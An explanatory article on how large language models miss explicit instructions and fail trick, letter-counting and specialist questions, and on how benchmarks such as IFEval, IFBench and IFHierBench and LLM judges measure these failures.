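# Missed Instructions and Wrong Answers to Trick and Specialist Questions in Large Language Models

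## What counts as a missed instruction or a trick-question failure

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. These programs solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, but they also make errors that a careful person reading the same prompt would rarely make. Some are missed instructions, such as writing five sentences when the prompt clearly asks for three. Others are wrong answers to trick questions, whose wording suggests one answer while their content requires another. A related error in medicine, law and other specialist fields is a fluent, confident answer that an expert would recognise as false.

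These failures look much alike in a model's output, and they also resemble errors with more ordinary causes, such as an ambiguous question or a fact the model never learned. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model arrives at an answer.

### How a model produces an answer

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text: a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark. A component known as the tokenizer cuts the text up, usually so that frequent words stay whole and rare ones fall into pieces. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer x₁ … xₙ to a prompt C is then a product:

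P(x₁, …, xₙ | C) = P(x₁ | C) × P(x₂ | C, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | C, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early mistake can carry through the rest of the answer.

Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. At this stage the model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on example prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring method rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more probable. The scores may come from human preferences or from a program that checks, for example, whether code runs. After these stages, an instruction in the prompt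 makes obedient answers more probable, but no rule forces the model to obey, so it sometimes doesn't follow the instruction.

Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Those steps become part of the input, so the final answer can build on them. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said in the company's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that models that fail a popular trick question are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Reasoning does not always help. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models on small tasks involving letters and strings. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes in 95.2% of cases without reasoning and 88.6% with it. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether reasoning was on.

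The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs, because the model chooses each token by a weighted random draw from the possible next tokens. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this draw and the parameter that governs it, the temperature. At temperature T, the chance of drawing a token is proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at temperature 1. If a model gives "three" a probability of 0.7 and "two" a probability of 0.3 at temperature 1, it answers "three" about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and should always do so at temperature 0.

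In practice, even temperature 0 leaves some variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when the same prompt was repeated at that setting, GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in 9%. At 0.7, almost every run produced new wording. One common explanation is that parallel operations on the chip finish in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes a different explanation from the company Thinking Machines, which is that servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the results change slightly as the batch size changes with the load. Such small changes matter mainly when the model gives competing tokens similar probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the effect was large for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or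 1.

A model may word its answer differently when a task is repeated, but this does not necessarily change whether the answer is judged correct. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran one task three times with GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature. The success rate stayed close to 96%, and the number of valid results stayed the same for 33 of 43 requirements but changed for the other ten.

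### The kinds of failure

Five kinds recur in the research, and a short example shows each.

- A missed constraint. A constraint is one explicit requirement that the prompt places on the answer. The prompt asks for a description of Lisbon in exactly three sentences, with no mention of the river. The answer has three sentences, and the second praises the view over the Tagus.
- A changed familiar question answered as the original. Which is heavier, a kilogram of steel or two kilograms of feathers? The model answers that they weigh the same, which is right for the well-known version with a kilogram of each.
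- A hidden requirement overlooked. This is an unstated condition that a sensible answer must meet. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away, a model recommends walking, which leaves the car at home.
- A false premise accepted. In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? The model answers 1921. She won two.
- A confident error in a specialist field. Can a patient with a penicillin allergy take co-amoxiclav? The model answers that it is a suitable alternative. Co-amoxiclav contains amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

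Some failures fit more than one category. The video maker Phil Nguyen told several chatbots that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how to drink from it. According to IBM, they replied that he could not, and ChatGPT concluded that it was a novelty cup. This failure could be classed under false premises, since the sealed end is not really the top, or under overlooked requirements, since a usable cup has to stand the right way up. Either works if the tester chooses the category and the correct answer before seeing any output.

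### Checks before counting an error

An answer should not count as a failure if a competent reader could defend it under some ordinary reading of the question, because the question is then ambiguous. Critics said this of the car-wash question, and Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, partly agrees, saying that a deliberately unclear question is a poor test of whether a model understands what the user wants. A simple safeguard is to have two people answer each question independently, without the answer key, and to drop or rewrite any question on which they differ. For questions in a specialist field, both people have to be specialists.

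The tester also has to know which model replied and what it answered. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral clip in which ChatGPT's voice mode miscounted the letters of a word while claiming to run on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so in this case. The recorded answer may also mislead. The website Opper puts one question to several models and tallies their votes. In one poll, GPT-5.2 reached the correct number in its reasoning and then voted for another. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the test is meant to measure, but a scorer who reads only the vote will misjudge the cause.

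The tester then repeats the question, each time in a fresh conversation. If an error occurs in 10% of runs, a single trial will miss it 90% of the time. Even after twenty correct answers in a row, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. *LLMbench* (2026), a program for comparing model outputs, automates three to twenty repeats and shows how much they overlap. It also tries small changes of wording, which is useful because an error may depend on one phrasing. The tester should report a rate, such as 14 wrong answers in 20 runs.

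Testers can also check whether the model supplies the relevant fact when asked for it alone. If a model recommends co-amoxiclav to the allergic patient, the tester opens a new conversation and asks what the drug contains. A wrong answer suggests a gap in knowledge, which would explain the error even without a trick. A correct answer shows that the model had the fact available but did not apply it. "What are the active ingredients of co-amoxiclav?" is a better follow-up than "Does co-amoxiclav contain a penicillin?", which hints at the answer.

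Open refusals should be counted separately. A model that writes "I have left out the home address" has not met the constraint, but the user can see that and act on it, rather than having to discover the omission. Clarifying questions also should not count as wrong answers, although a model that asks one every time is of little use. When a question rests on a false premise, declining to answer it as posed may be the right response.

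The remaining errors come from how the tokenizer splits text. They can look like carelessness or faulty logic, and two examples made them famous.

### Counting letters and comparing decimals

In 2024, people often embarrassed chatbots by asking how many r's are in "strawberry". The answer is three, but many models said two. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, recalls that most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested letter counting on 500 English words. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82.4% of cases, and eight openly available models did so in 27% to 61%.

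The usual explanation is tokenization. A model may receive "strawberry" as two or three chunks, each represented by a list of numbers that does not include its spelling. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that if the model has not learned how many r's the chunk "str" contains, its count is wrong from the first step. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes a workaround that fits this explanation. GPT-4 answered correctly when users first asked it to list the letters and then asked for the number of r's in the list.

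Tokenization does not fully explain why models miscount letters. When Xu and Ma forced the tokenizer to split the word into single letters, the models did no better, and some did worse. Reasoning before answering did help, and it brought GPT-4o to a perfect score. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), the models could recognise which letters a word contained but failed to count them, and most failed on words in which a letter appears more than twice. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, examined the internals of small open models whose answers were close to random guessing. A simple classifier could read the correct count from the models' early and middle layers, but components in the last layers then suppressed it in favour of a wrong number.

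Larni and colleagues offer the best recent evidence on the other side. Without reasoning, and with no worked examples in the prompt, accuracy at giving the length of an English word fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so this decline alone is weak evidence that tokens are the cause. A cleaner test compares English words with random strings of the same length, which tokenizers break into smaller pieces, exposing more of the letters. Across all tasks, only 25 of 197 comparisons showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Tokenization seems to be one of several causes of miscounting.

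Two follow-up prompts help to determine whether hidden letters caused a particular miscount. In the first, the tester asks the model to spell the word before counting. If the model spells the word correctly but still miscounts, hidden letters cannot be the whole explanation. In Opper's *How many r's in Strawberry?*, for example, Llama 4 Scout listed all ten letters correctly and then counted two r's. A correct count after spelling is harder to interpret, because spelling both exposes the letters and gives the model extra steps to work through the problem. In the second, the tester puts hyphens between the letters and asks for only the number, which exposes the letters without the extra steps.

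Current models mostly pass the original question of how many r's are in "strawberry". Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered three in a 2026 poll on Opper. Some still fail similar questions. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry". In a single informal trial, TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 got that word right but counted two r's in "cranberry", which has three. In the September clip that Landymore described, the voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly but insisted that it has three e's, when it has four. According to PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'*, Google's search summaries found two p's in "Google", an answer that later disappeared in one browser but persisted in another.

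A year earlier, the blogger minimaxir (2025) had gone beyond such anecdotes by testing models repeatedly. Ten models answered the "strawberry" question 100 times each, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash made any mistakes. On "blueberry", with 274 runs, most models were again perfect, but GPT-5 Chat repeatedly claimed three b's. These results undercut the view that no LLM can count letters. The difference between the two words also suggests that developers had put "strawberry" into their training data, though this is only a reasonable guess. A correct answer to "strawberry" is now weak evidence of whether a model can count letters.

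The decimal example is about as old. When asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, models chose 9.11, an error that *Number Cookbook* (2024) recorded among other lapses in basic arithmetic. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, traces it to the tokenizer, which often splits the numbers into "9", ".", "11" and "9", ".", "9", leaving 11 to be compared with 9. In a transcript in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), a small Qwen model compared 9.11 with 9.8 and reasoned that .11 is larger than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Tokenization makes this mistake easy but may not be necessary for it, since schoolchildren make it too. The question is also ambiguous, because 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software versions and numbered sections. A fair test specifies that the numbers are decimals, and a useful variant replaces 9.9 with 9.90, which removes the misleading cue without changing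 the value.

There is less evidence on how well newer models compare decimals. Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on a range of number tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed accurate at comparing decimals at much greater lengths than the other two. Ni reports no separate score for the famous pair. Across all the tasks, extended reasoning raised Gemini 3's accuracy on longer, unfamiliar inputs from 63.4% to 85.0% but lowered it on ordinary ones from 92.5% to 86.4%, using about 21 times as many tokens. Some of Ni's figures call for caution. Gemini 3 on its minimal setting scored 26.4% on a set of school word problems, while Ni puts leading models above 95% on the older set from which it derives. This gap could come as much from how the test extracted the answers as from the arithmetic.

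### Sorting five answers

The following answers are invented. In each case one check settles what the tester should record.

1. Question: "Which months have 28 days?" Answer: "February." The answer key says all twelve, since every month has at least 28 days. But "have 28 days" ordinarily means exactly 28, and most people would answer as the model did. The question is unsound, and the tester rewrites it or drops it.

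2. Question: "Which is heavier, a kilogram of steel or two kilograms of feathers?" Answer: "They weigh the same." In twenty runs the model gives this answer once and the correct one nineteen times. Repetition settles the case: the familiar version did displace the changed one, but rarely. The tester records one error in twenty, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%.

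3. Question: "How wide is the largest moon of Venus?" Answer: "About 300 kilometres." Venus has no moons. In a new conversation the tester asks how many moons Venus has, and the model answers "none" every time. The fact was available, so this is a false premise accepted. Had the model answered "two", the tester would have recorded a gap in knowledge.

4. Prompt: "Summarise this letter in 50 words and include the sender's home address." Answer: a 50-word summary, followed by a note that the model has left out the address for privacy. A program that looks only for the address would report a missed constraint. The note makes it an open refusal. Whether the refusal was reasonable is a separate matter.

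5. Prompt: "Give me a synonym for 'thankful' with exactly eight letters." Answer: "Appreciative." The word has twelve letters, and "grateful" would have fitted. Asked for the length of "appreciative" as a bare number, the model says eight; given the same word with hyphens between the letters, it says twelve. The constraint is still unmet and counts as such in the score, but the split into tokens explains the error, and the tester should not take it as a sign that the model would also ignore a limit on words or sentences.

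## Checking explicit instructions with a program

Program-checked constraints are those that a short program can check from the text of the answer alone, without human judgement. In the Lisbon example, a program can count the sentences and report whether there are three. It cannot reliably check that the answer leaves out the river, because a search for the word "river" would miss "the Tagus". *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) cites a study of developers' prompts in which a program could check over 80% of the constraints on the output, such as required fields, formats, lengths and keywords.

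A program always gives the same answer the same score, and it costs almost nothing to run. But it checks only the constraints. A 400-word article on the wrong subject passes a test for at least 400 words, so a high score does not mean the answers were good.

### IFEval and its scores

Most tests of this kind derive from IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts, typically with one to three constraints each, drawn from 25 types. For example, a model might have to write a blog post of at least 400 words, reply entirely in capitals, or give a list with exactly four bullet points.

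IFEval reports results in two ways. Prompt-level accuracy is the task pass rate, the share of prompts on which the model meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the constraint pass rate, the share of single constraints met. For N prompts, where Cᵢ is the set of constraints on prompt i and 1[c] is 1 if the answer meets constraint c and 0 if it does not:

task pass rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ ∏_{c∈Cᵢ} 1[c]

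constraint pass rate = Σᵢ Σ_{c∈Cᵢ} 1[c] ÷ Σᵢ |Cᵢ|

The product in the top line is 1 only if every constraint on that prompt is met. Suppose a test has three prompts, with one, two and three constraints, and the model breaks one constraint in the last prompt. It meets five of the six constraints (83%) but completes only two of the three tasks (67%). The task pass rate is the relevant figure for someone who needs the whole answer to be right.

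IFEval also has strict and loose scoring. In strict scoring, the program checks the answer as the model wrote it. In loose scoring, it also checks copies with the asterisks for bold and italic text, the first line, the last line, or a combination of these removed. The answer passes if any version passes. Loose scoring can therefore accept an answer that opens with "Sure, here is your summary", but it also accepts some answers that break the instruction. If the limit is 100 words and the model writes 108, with 12 in the last line, the copy without that line passes even though the user received an answer that was too long. Strict scoring is better when other software will use the output unedited.

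IFEval scores are now so high that the benchmark barely separates the strongest models. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured strict task pass rates of 61.6% for an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 95.9% for GPT-5. Mao and Chen report that even some models with fewer than 10 billion parameters exceed 80%.

Dong and colleagues had to repair some of IFEval's prompts and programs before running their tests. One prompt required the letter o at least six times, but the program checked for fewer than six, so a model that followed the instruction would have failed. Another required the "#" character, which the program could not count because it accepted only letters. A third required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to use no commas, which no answer could do. These errors affected few prompts,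 but when models score around 95%, a few bad prompts can account for a good part of the remaining failures.

### Why IFBench added new constraints

A high score can also reflect training on the kinds of constraints in the test. IFEval's 25 constraint types are public, and developers can use programs like its checkers to reward a model during training. The model may then become good at those types without becoming much better at following instructions in general.

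*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin et al., 2025) introduces IFBench to test whether models overfit to IFEval's 25 constraint types. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 constraint types that IFEval lacks. A model that does well on IFEval but poorly on IFBench has probably learned the familiar constraints rather than the general skill. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) cites IFBench as evidence that models do overfit.

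One of Mao and Chen's results fits this explanation. Of the constraints they tested on seven models, an exact number of characters was the hardest. The models met it 53.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% for an exact number of words. Mao and Chen point out that IFEval checks word counts but not exact character counts, so models have probably had less practice with characters. This is plausible but untested, and tokenization may also make characters harder to count than words.

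### Building a set of prompts

Vasileva's August 2026 study is the most detailed recent example of how to build such a test. She wrote programs to check 36 types of constraint, then prompted models to write short texts on a given topic while following one to twelve of these constraints at once.

The prompt has to define anything that the program and the model might count differently. Vasileva's prompts define a word as any string of characters between spaces, so "state-of-the-art" is one word. Without this definition, a model could reasonably count it as four words and fail the check.

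The constraints in a prompt must also be compatible. A 50-word answer cannot have six sentences of at least ten words each, which would take 60 words, and no answer can include "telephone" while avoiding the letter e. Vasileva's program rejected such combinations before any model was tested. It rejected about 32% of random combinations of four constraints and about 98% of combinations of twelve. The remaining twelve-constraint prompts therefore contain a smaller proportion of constraints that clash with others than the shorter prompts do.

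She also included 444 deliberately impossible prompts. No model passed any of them, which is good evidence that the programs do not approve contradictory answers. A tester with fewer resources can write a few correct and incorrect answers by hand and run the program on them.

Finally, the program has to find where the answer starts and stops. Vasileva told the models to put it between a pair of tags. Twelve of the 15 models did so at least 90% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the program checked the whole output, including any reasoning the model had written out, so a correct answer could fail because of the text around it. Leaving out the tags is a missed instruction, but it should count as one failure, not as a failure of every other constraint in the prompt.

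The limit on output length can similarly distort results. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens, and some used much of that on reasoning. When Vasileva gave Claude Opus 4.7 a limit of 16,384 tokens, it rose from tenth place to second. Her ranking is therefore a rough guide to which models follow instructions best.

### What happens as constraints are added

Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability p, and meeting one has no effect on the chance of meeting another. It meets two constraints with probability p × p, and all k of them with probability p^k. This falls quickly even when p is high:

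| Chance of meeting one constraint | All 5 | All 10 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A model that meets each constraint 95% of the time would thus fail four in ten tasks with ten constraints. To complete 90% of those tasks, it would have to meet each constraint about 99% of the time.

Vasileva's results show the same steep fall. At eight constraints per prompt, the 15 models met 40.7% of single constraints on average but completed only 5.7% of tasks. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below half of tasks completed at seven constraints, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so at six. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest models in the study, so later ones may well do better, but the arithmetic applies to any model that sometimes misses a single constraint.

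The formula does not fit her data exactly, for two reasons. One is that p is not fixed, because each added constraint makes the others harder to meet. The average constraint pass rate was about 71% when a prompt had one constraint, and it fell to roughly 92% of its previous value with each additional constraint.

Failures are also not fully independent. With an average p of 0.407, the formula predicts that models would meet all eight constraints 0.08% of the time, far below the measured 5.7%. Part of the gap comes from averaging over very different models, since a few strong ones account for most of the successes. Applying the formula to each model's own pass rate and then averaging gives about 1.5%. Failures that occur together probably explain much of the rest. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints when there were six per prompt, so the formula predicts that it would complete 40% of tasks, but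 it completed at least half.

Vasileva used the φ coefficient to measure whether pairs of constraints tend to fail together. It is 0 for unrelated outcomes and 1 when two constraints always pass or fail together. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067. The highest values, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, if the first letters of five sentences must spell a word, an answer with four sentences breaks both that constraint and a separate requirement for five sentences. She concludes that failures are nearly independent, which is fair for most pairs. Still, a tester should measure the task pass rate directly, because an estimate from the average constraint pass rate can be far too low.

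With each added constraint, those on the structure of a text, such as its number of sentences or paragraphs, also lost twice as much of their original pass rate as those on particular words or letters. Avoiding one forbidden word stayed easy, with a pass rate of about 90% over the whole study, but the models managed to use no word twice in only 28.4% of answers. Those same answers averaged 78.6% under a scoring method that gives partial credit for near misses. Partial credit can show that a model understood the instruction, but it greatly overstates how often the model carried it out.

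A tester learns more from running five different prompts once each than from running one prompt five times. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. If attempts were independent, at least one of N would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The actual improvement over a single attempt was about two-fifths of what this formula predicts, because the models tended to fail on the same prompts each time.

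IFScale has far more instructions per prompt, but they are all of one simple kind. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) had models write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given keywords. At 500, the best model included about 68% of them. That figure is a constraint pass rate, and including a word is among the easiest constraints in Vasileva's study, so it doesn't show a better result than hers. The task pass rate would be almost uninformative at this scale, because even a model that included each keyword with 99.9% probability would produce a complete report only 61% of the time.

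### Constraints on part of an answer

Most constraints in the tests so far apply to the whole answer, but real prompts often set rules for one part of it. For example, a developer might request a news brief in JSON, a structured format that other software can read, with a headline and a list of three bullet points. The headline must contain the words "report" and "policy" and be at most 60 characters long, and each bullet point must be at most 15 words long.

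A program that searches the whole answer would accept "report" in a bullet point even if the headline lacked it. IFHierBench, the test by Mao and Chen, avoids this by locating each part before checking it. The program reads the JSON object, finds the headline inside it, and then looks for the two words there. If it cannot find the headline, every constraint on the headline fails.

The 600 prompts are split equally among four nesting depths, from 0 (no nesting) to 3 (three levels of parts within parts). All seven models did much worse on prompts with any nesting. GPT-5.5 completed 86.7% of tasks at depth 0, 49.3% at depth 1 and 35.3% at depth 3. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 78.7% at depth 0 to 22.7% at depth 3, where none of the other five models exceeded 6%. GPT-5.5 and Claude both ran with reasoning set to high, which may partly explain their lead.

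Nesting is probably not the only cause of this decline, since deeper prompts also have more constraints. Gemini 3 Flash's overall constraint pass rate was 24.1%, but the unweighted average of its rates at the four depths is 38.2%. Each depth has the same number of prompts, so the overall rate can be this low only if the deeper prompts contain more constraints. A cleaner experiment would vary the nesting depth while keeping the number of constraints fixed.

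The p^k formula is especially misleading here. Suppose a model produces a readable JSON object 70% of the time and, when it does, meets each of four constraints inside the object 95% of the time. It meets all five constraints in 0.70 × 0.95⁴, or 57%, of tasks. Its constraint pass rate is about 67%, because all four inner constraints fail whenever the object is unreadable. Putting 0.67 into the formula for five constraints would give a task pass rate of only about 14%. The tester should report failures of the outer structure separately, since fixing the structure could also fix many of the inner failures.

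### Changing the wording

A model may follow an instruction in one form and miss it in another. To measure this, Dong and colleagues extended IFEval into IFEval++, which has ten versions of each of the 541 prompts. These are the original, three that reword it, three that add a compatible requirement the program does not score, and three that slightly change the task or the constraint, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. A language model wrote the new versions, and another checked them for errors. A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten versions.

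GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on this measure, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%. The models' ranking also changed. For example, Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th among the 26 openly available models on IFEval to 7th on IFEval++.

Some of this decline would occur even if the prompts stayed the same, because passing ten times is harder than passing once. Dong and colleagues checked this by giving some models each original prompt ten times, with random variation between runs. Llama 3.3 70B scored 92.1% on a single run and passed all ten repeats on 85.6% of prompts. When given ten different versions of each prompt, it passed all ten on 71.0% of prompts. The drop from 85.6% to 71.0% is a better estimate of the effect of changing the prompts than the full drop from 92.1%.

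Rewording alone had much less effect. Llama 3.3 70B passed the original and all three rewordings on 88.9% of prompts, and GPT-5 did so on 90.4%. The other versions caused more failures, perhaps because an extra requirement or a new number changes the task. IFEval++ is good evidence that a model may fail a prompt similar to one it passed, but weaker evidence that wording is the cause.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of wording more carefully in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (October 2026). They gave up to 13 models 100 short factual tasks, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and changed only the sentence that stated the length. They ran every version three times and counted the words with the same program. Their main results leave out two Gemini models whose recorded outputs scored near zero.

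The remaining 11 models complied 49.2% of the time with the plain instruction "Answer using exactly N words" and 18.7% of the time with "Use no word count except N". Of the pairs of models with a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% swapped places. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain wording but fifth with the other, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first. A tester who used only one wording could draw the wrong conclusion about which model follows length limits better.

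The results suggest that negative phrasing is not the full explanation for lower compliance. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain instruction. In a further comparison with nine models, compliance was 54.9% for the plain instruction, 36.7% for a positive sentence that put the number at the end, and 33.8% for an instruction to avoid any other number of words. Sentence length and the position of the number also seem to matter.

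Rewording an instruction also reduced compliance even when people still understood it. All five human annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, yet the models complied with it 12.2 percentage points less often than with the plain version. Five people are a small sample, but their agreement makes it unlikely that the instruction was simply ambiguous.

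The effect of an "avoid" wording depends on the constraint. Six models used a keyword exactly once in 77.4% of answers with the plain wording and 44.3% with the "avoid" wording. For a length of 8 to 12 words, which leaves more room for error, the figures were 89.4% and 80.6%. For JSON output, compliance was higher with the "avoid" wording, at 20.6% compared with 13.1%. In most of the JSON failures, the program could not read the output at all. The rule allowed no text outside the object, so a single introductory sentence was enough to fail. IFEval's JSON prompts are more lenient and allow the usual code-block marks around the object.

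These effects are much larger than those of the rewordings in IFEval++, probably because exact word counts are harder to meet than most of IFEval's constraints and because Zhan and colleagues chose some sentences few users would write. They also ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, while Dong and colleagues left reasoning on where a model had it. For an ordinary test, it makes sense to write several versions that users might type, have someone confirm that they mean the same thing, and report both the average and the lowest score.

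### Looking at what the checker counted

Vasileva's study shows that the results of even a simple program, one that searches text for a forbidden letter, can need a lot of interpretation. Her prompts told the models not to use a certain letter anywhere, and the program recorded 5,267 failures across the 15 models. She sorted these failures into four groups.

In 4,022 cases (76%), the forbidden letter appeared in the model's attempt at the text. In 989 cases (19%), it appeared in an explanation that the task could not be done. In 210 cases (4%), it appeared in a restatement of the rule, such as "I will avoid the letter k" at the start of an answer. The last 46 cases (1%) arose because the program treated upper-case and lower-case letters as the same.

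The overall figures conceal large differences between models:

| Model | All failures | Used the letter by mistake | Refused | Restated the rule | Upper or lower case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 50 | 443 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 8 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 465 | 455 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 146 | 72 | 28 | 46 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 628 | 566 | 3 | 30 | 29 |
| All 15 models | 5,267 | 4,022 | 989 | 210 | 46 |

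GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3 235B had about the same number of failures when told to avoid a letter, but GPT-5.2 usually declined to try, while Qwen nearly always tried and failed. The refusals are still failures of a sort, because Vasileva's program had already removed the combinations of constraints that it identified as impossible, but they call for a different remedy.

Restating the rule violates the instruction, which allowed no exceptions. But the text that follows may be fine, and asking the model to give only the text might solve the problem. Whether the upper-case and lower-case failures count as violations depends on what the prompt meant. A reader could reasonably think that a prompt forbidding "k" allows "K", so the prompt should state whether both are forbidden.

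Vasileva sorted the failures with another program, which also makes errors. An early version found only eight restatements. She then read some of the supposed mistakes, saw that several were restatements, and widened the program's search. She reports a new total of 114 when describing this change but 210 in her table, so the number of restatements is uncertain. There are so many refusals that this discrepancy doesn't affect the main point.

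The program can also pass answers that it should fail, and reading only the failures will never reveal this. One of Vasileva's constraints required a certain number of code blocks. Of the answers that passed, 82.4% had empty blocks, including every passing answer from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Her written specification requires non-empty blocks, but the program evidently did not enforce this. Reading about twenty passing answers for each type of constraint would expose an error this common, and requiring at least one line of code in each block would fix it.

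## Checking instructions that need judgement, across a conversation

A short program cannot check whether an email sounds polite or an explanation suits a ten-year-old, because that depends on what the text means. People can, but grading thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive. Most recent tests instead break such an instruction into yes/no questions, called rubric items, and have a second language model, the LLM judge, answer them.

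Many of these tests use conversations, because users often state a rule once and expect it to hold in later replies. Other rules come from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's first message. A turn is one user message and the reply to it.

### Writing the rubric items

A rubric item should cover one requirement and point to something that a reader can find in the answer. Human experts wrote the 1,645 prompts and conversations in *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), along with a rubric for each. In one example, a user wants hiking suggestions for the Ozarks. The rubric has separate items for whether the answer recommends five to eight hikes, lists them from shortest to longest, and replaces two trails from the previous reply. An item such as "Is the tone right for children?" is harder to apply consistently. "Does the answer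 explain every technical term?" is clearer, although an answer could pass it and still be too difficult for children.

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) automatically screened constraints taken from real chats. They tried each constraint on 100 tasks and had three LLM judges mark the answers. They kept a constraint only if all three judges agreed on at least 70% of the tasks, a rule meant to remove vague requests such as "Write a creative response". They also dropped constraints that models usually met without being told to, such as answering in proper English. Agreement among LLM judges does not show that people would agree with them, so a tester still needs some human labels.

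It also helps if the judge can answer from the final reply alone. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which a user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. The judge sees only the last reply and must decide whether any recipe contains nuts. With questions like this, the judge agreed with human raters about 94% of the time, compared with about 37% when it saw the whole conversation and general criteria for passing. Models failed roughly three quarters of these tests, so a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with the raters much more often than 37% of the time. Both the question and the amount of text changed, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

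The allergy example also shows what MultiChallenge adds to other tests. Besides rules from the first turn, its 273 conversations cover facts the user mentioned in passing, edits to earlier versions of a document, and consistency with the model's earlier replies.

### Validating the judge

Before relying on a judge, the tester has people label a sample of the same answers. Two people should label each answer, because how often they agree indicates how well a judge could reasonably do.

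Raw agreement is misleading when most answers pass. If two graders each pass 90% of items at random, they still agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, provides a good model for this check. Six people labelled 90 responses, two people per response. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (κ of 0.71 and 0.76, respectively). *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a κ of 0.76 on 664 rubric items, although the human labels came from two of the paper's authors.

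These results do not hold for every rubric. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of programming agents, judges agreed strongly with people on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read. They did worse on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything it did through a long log. Testers can compare candidate judges using the 3,486 rubric-item verdicts with human-verified labels in *RubricEval* (2026), but they should still check the chosen judge on the rubric they plan to use.

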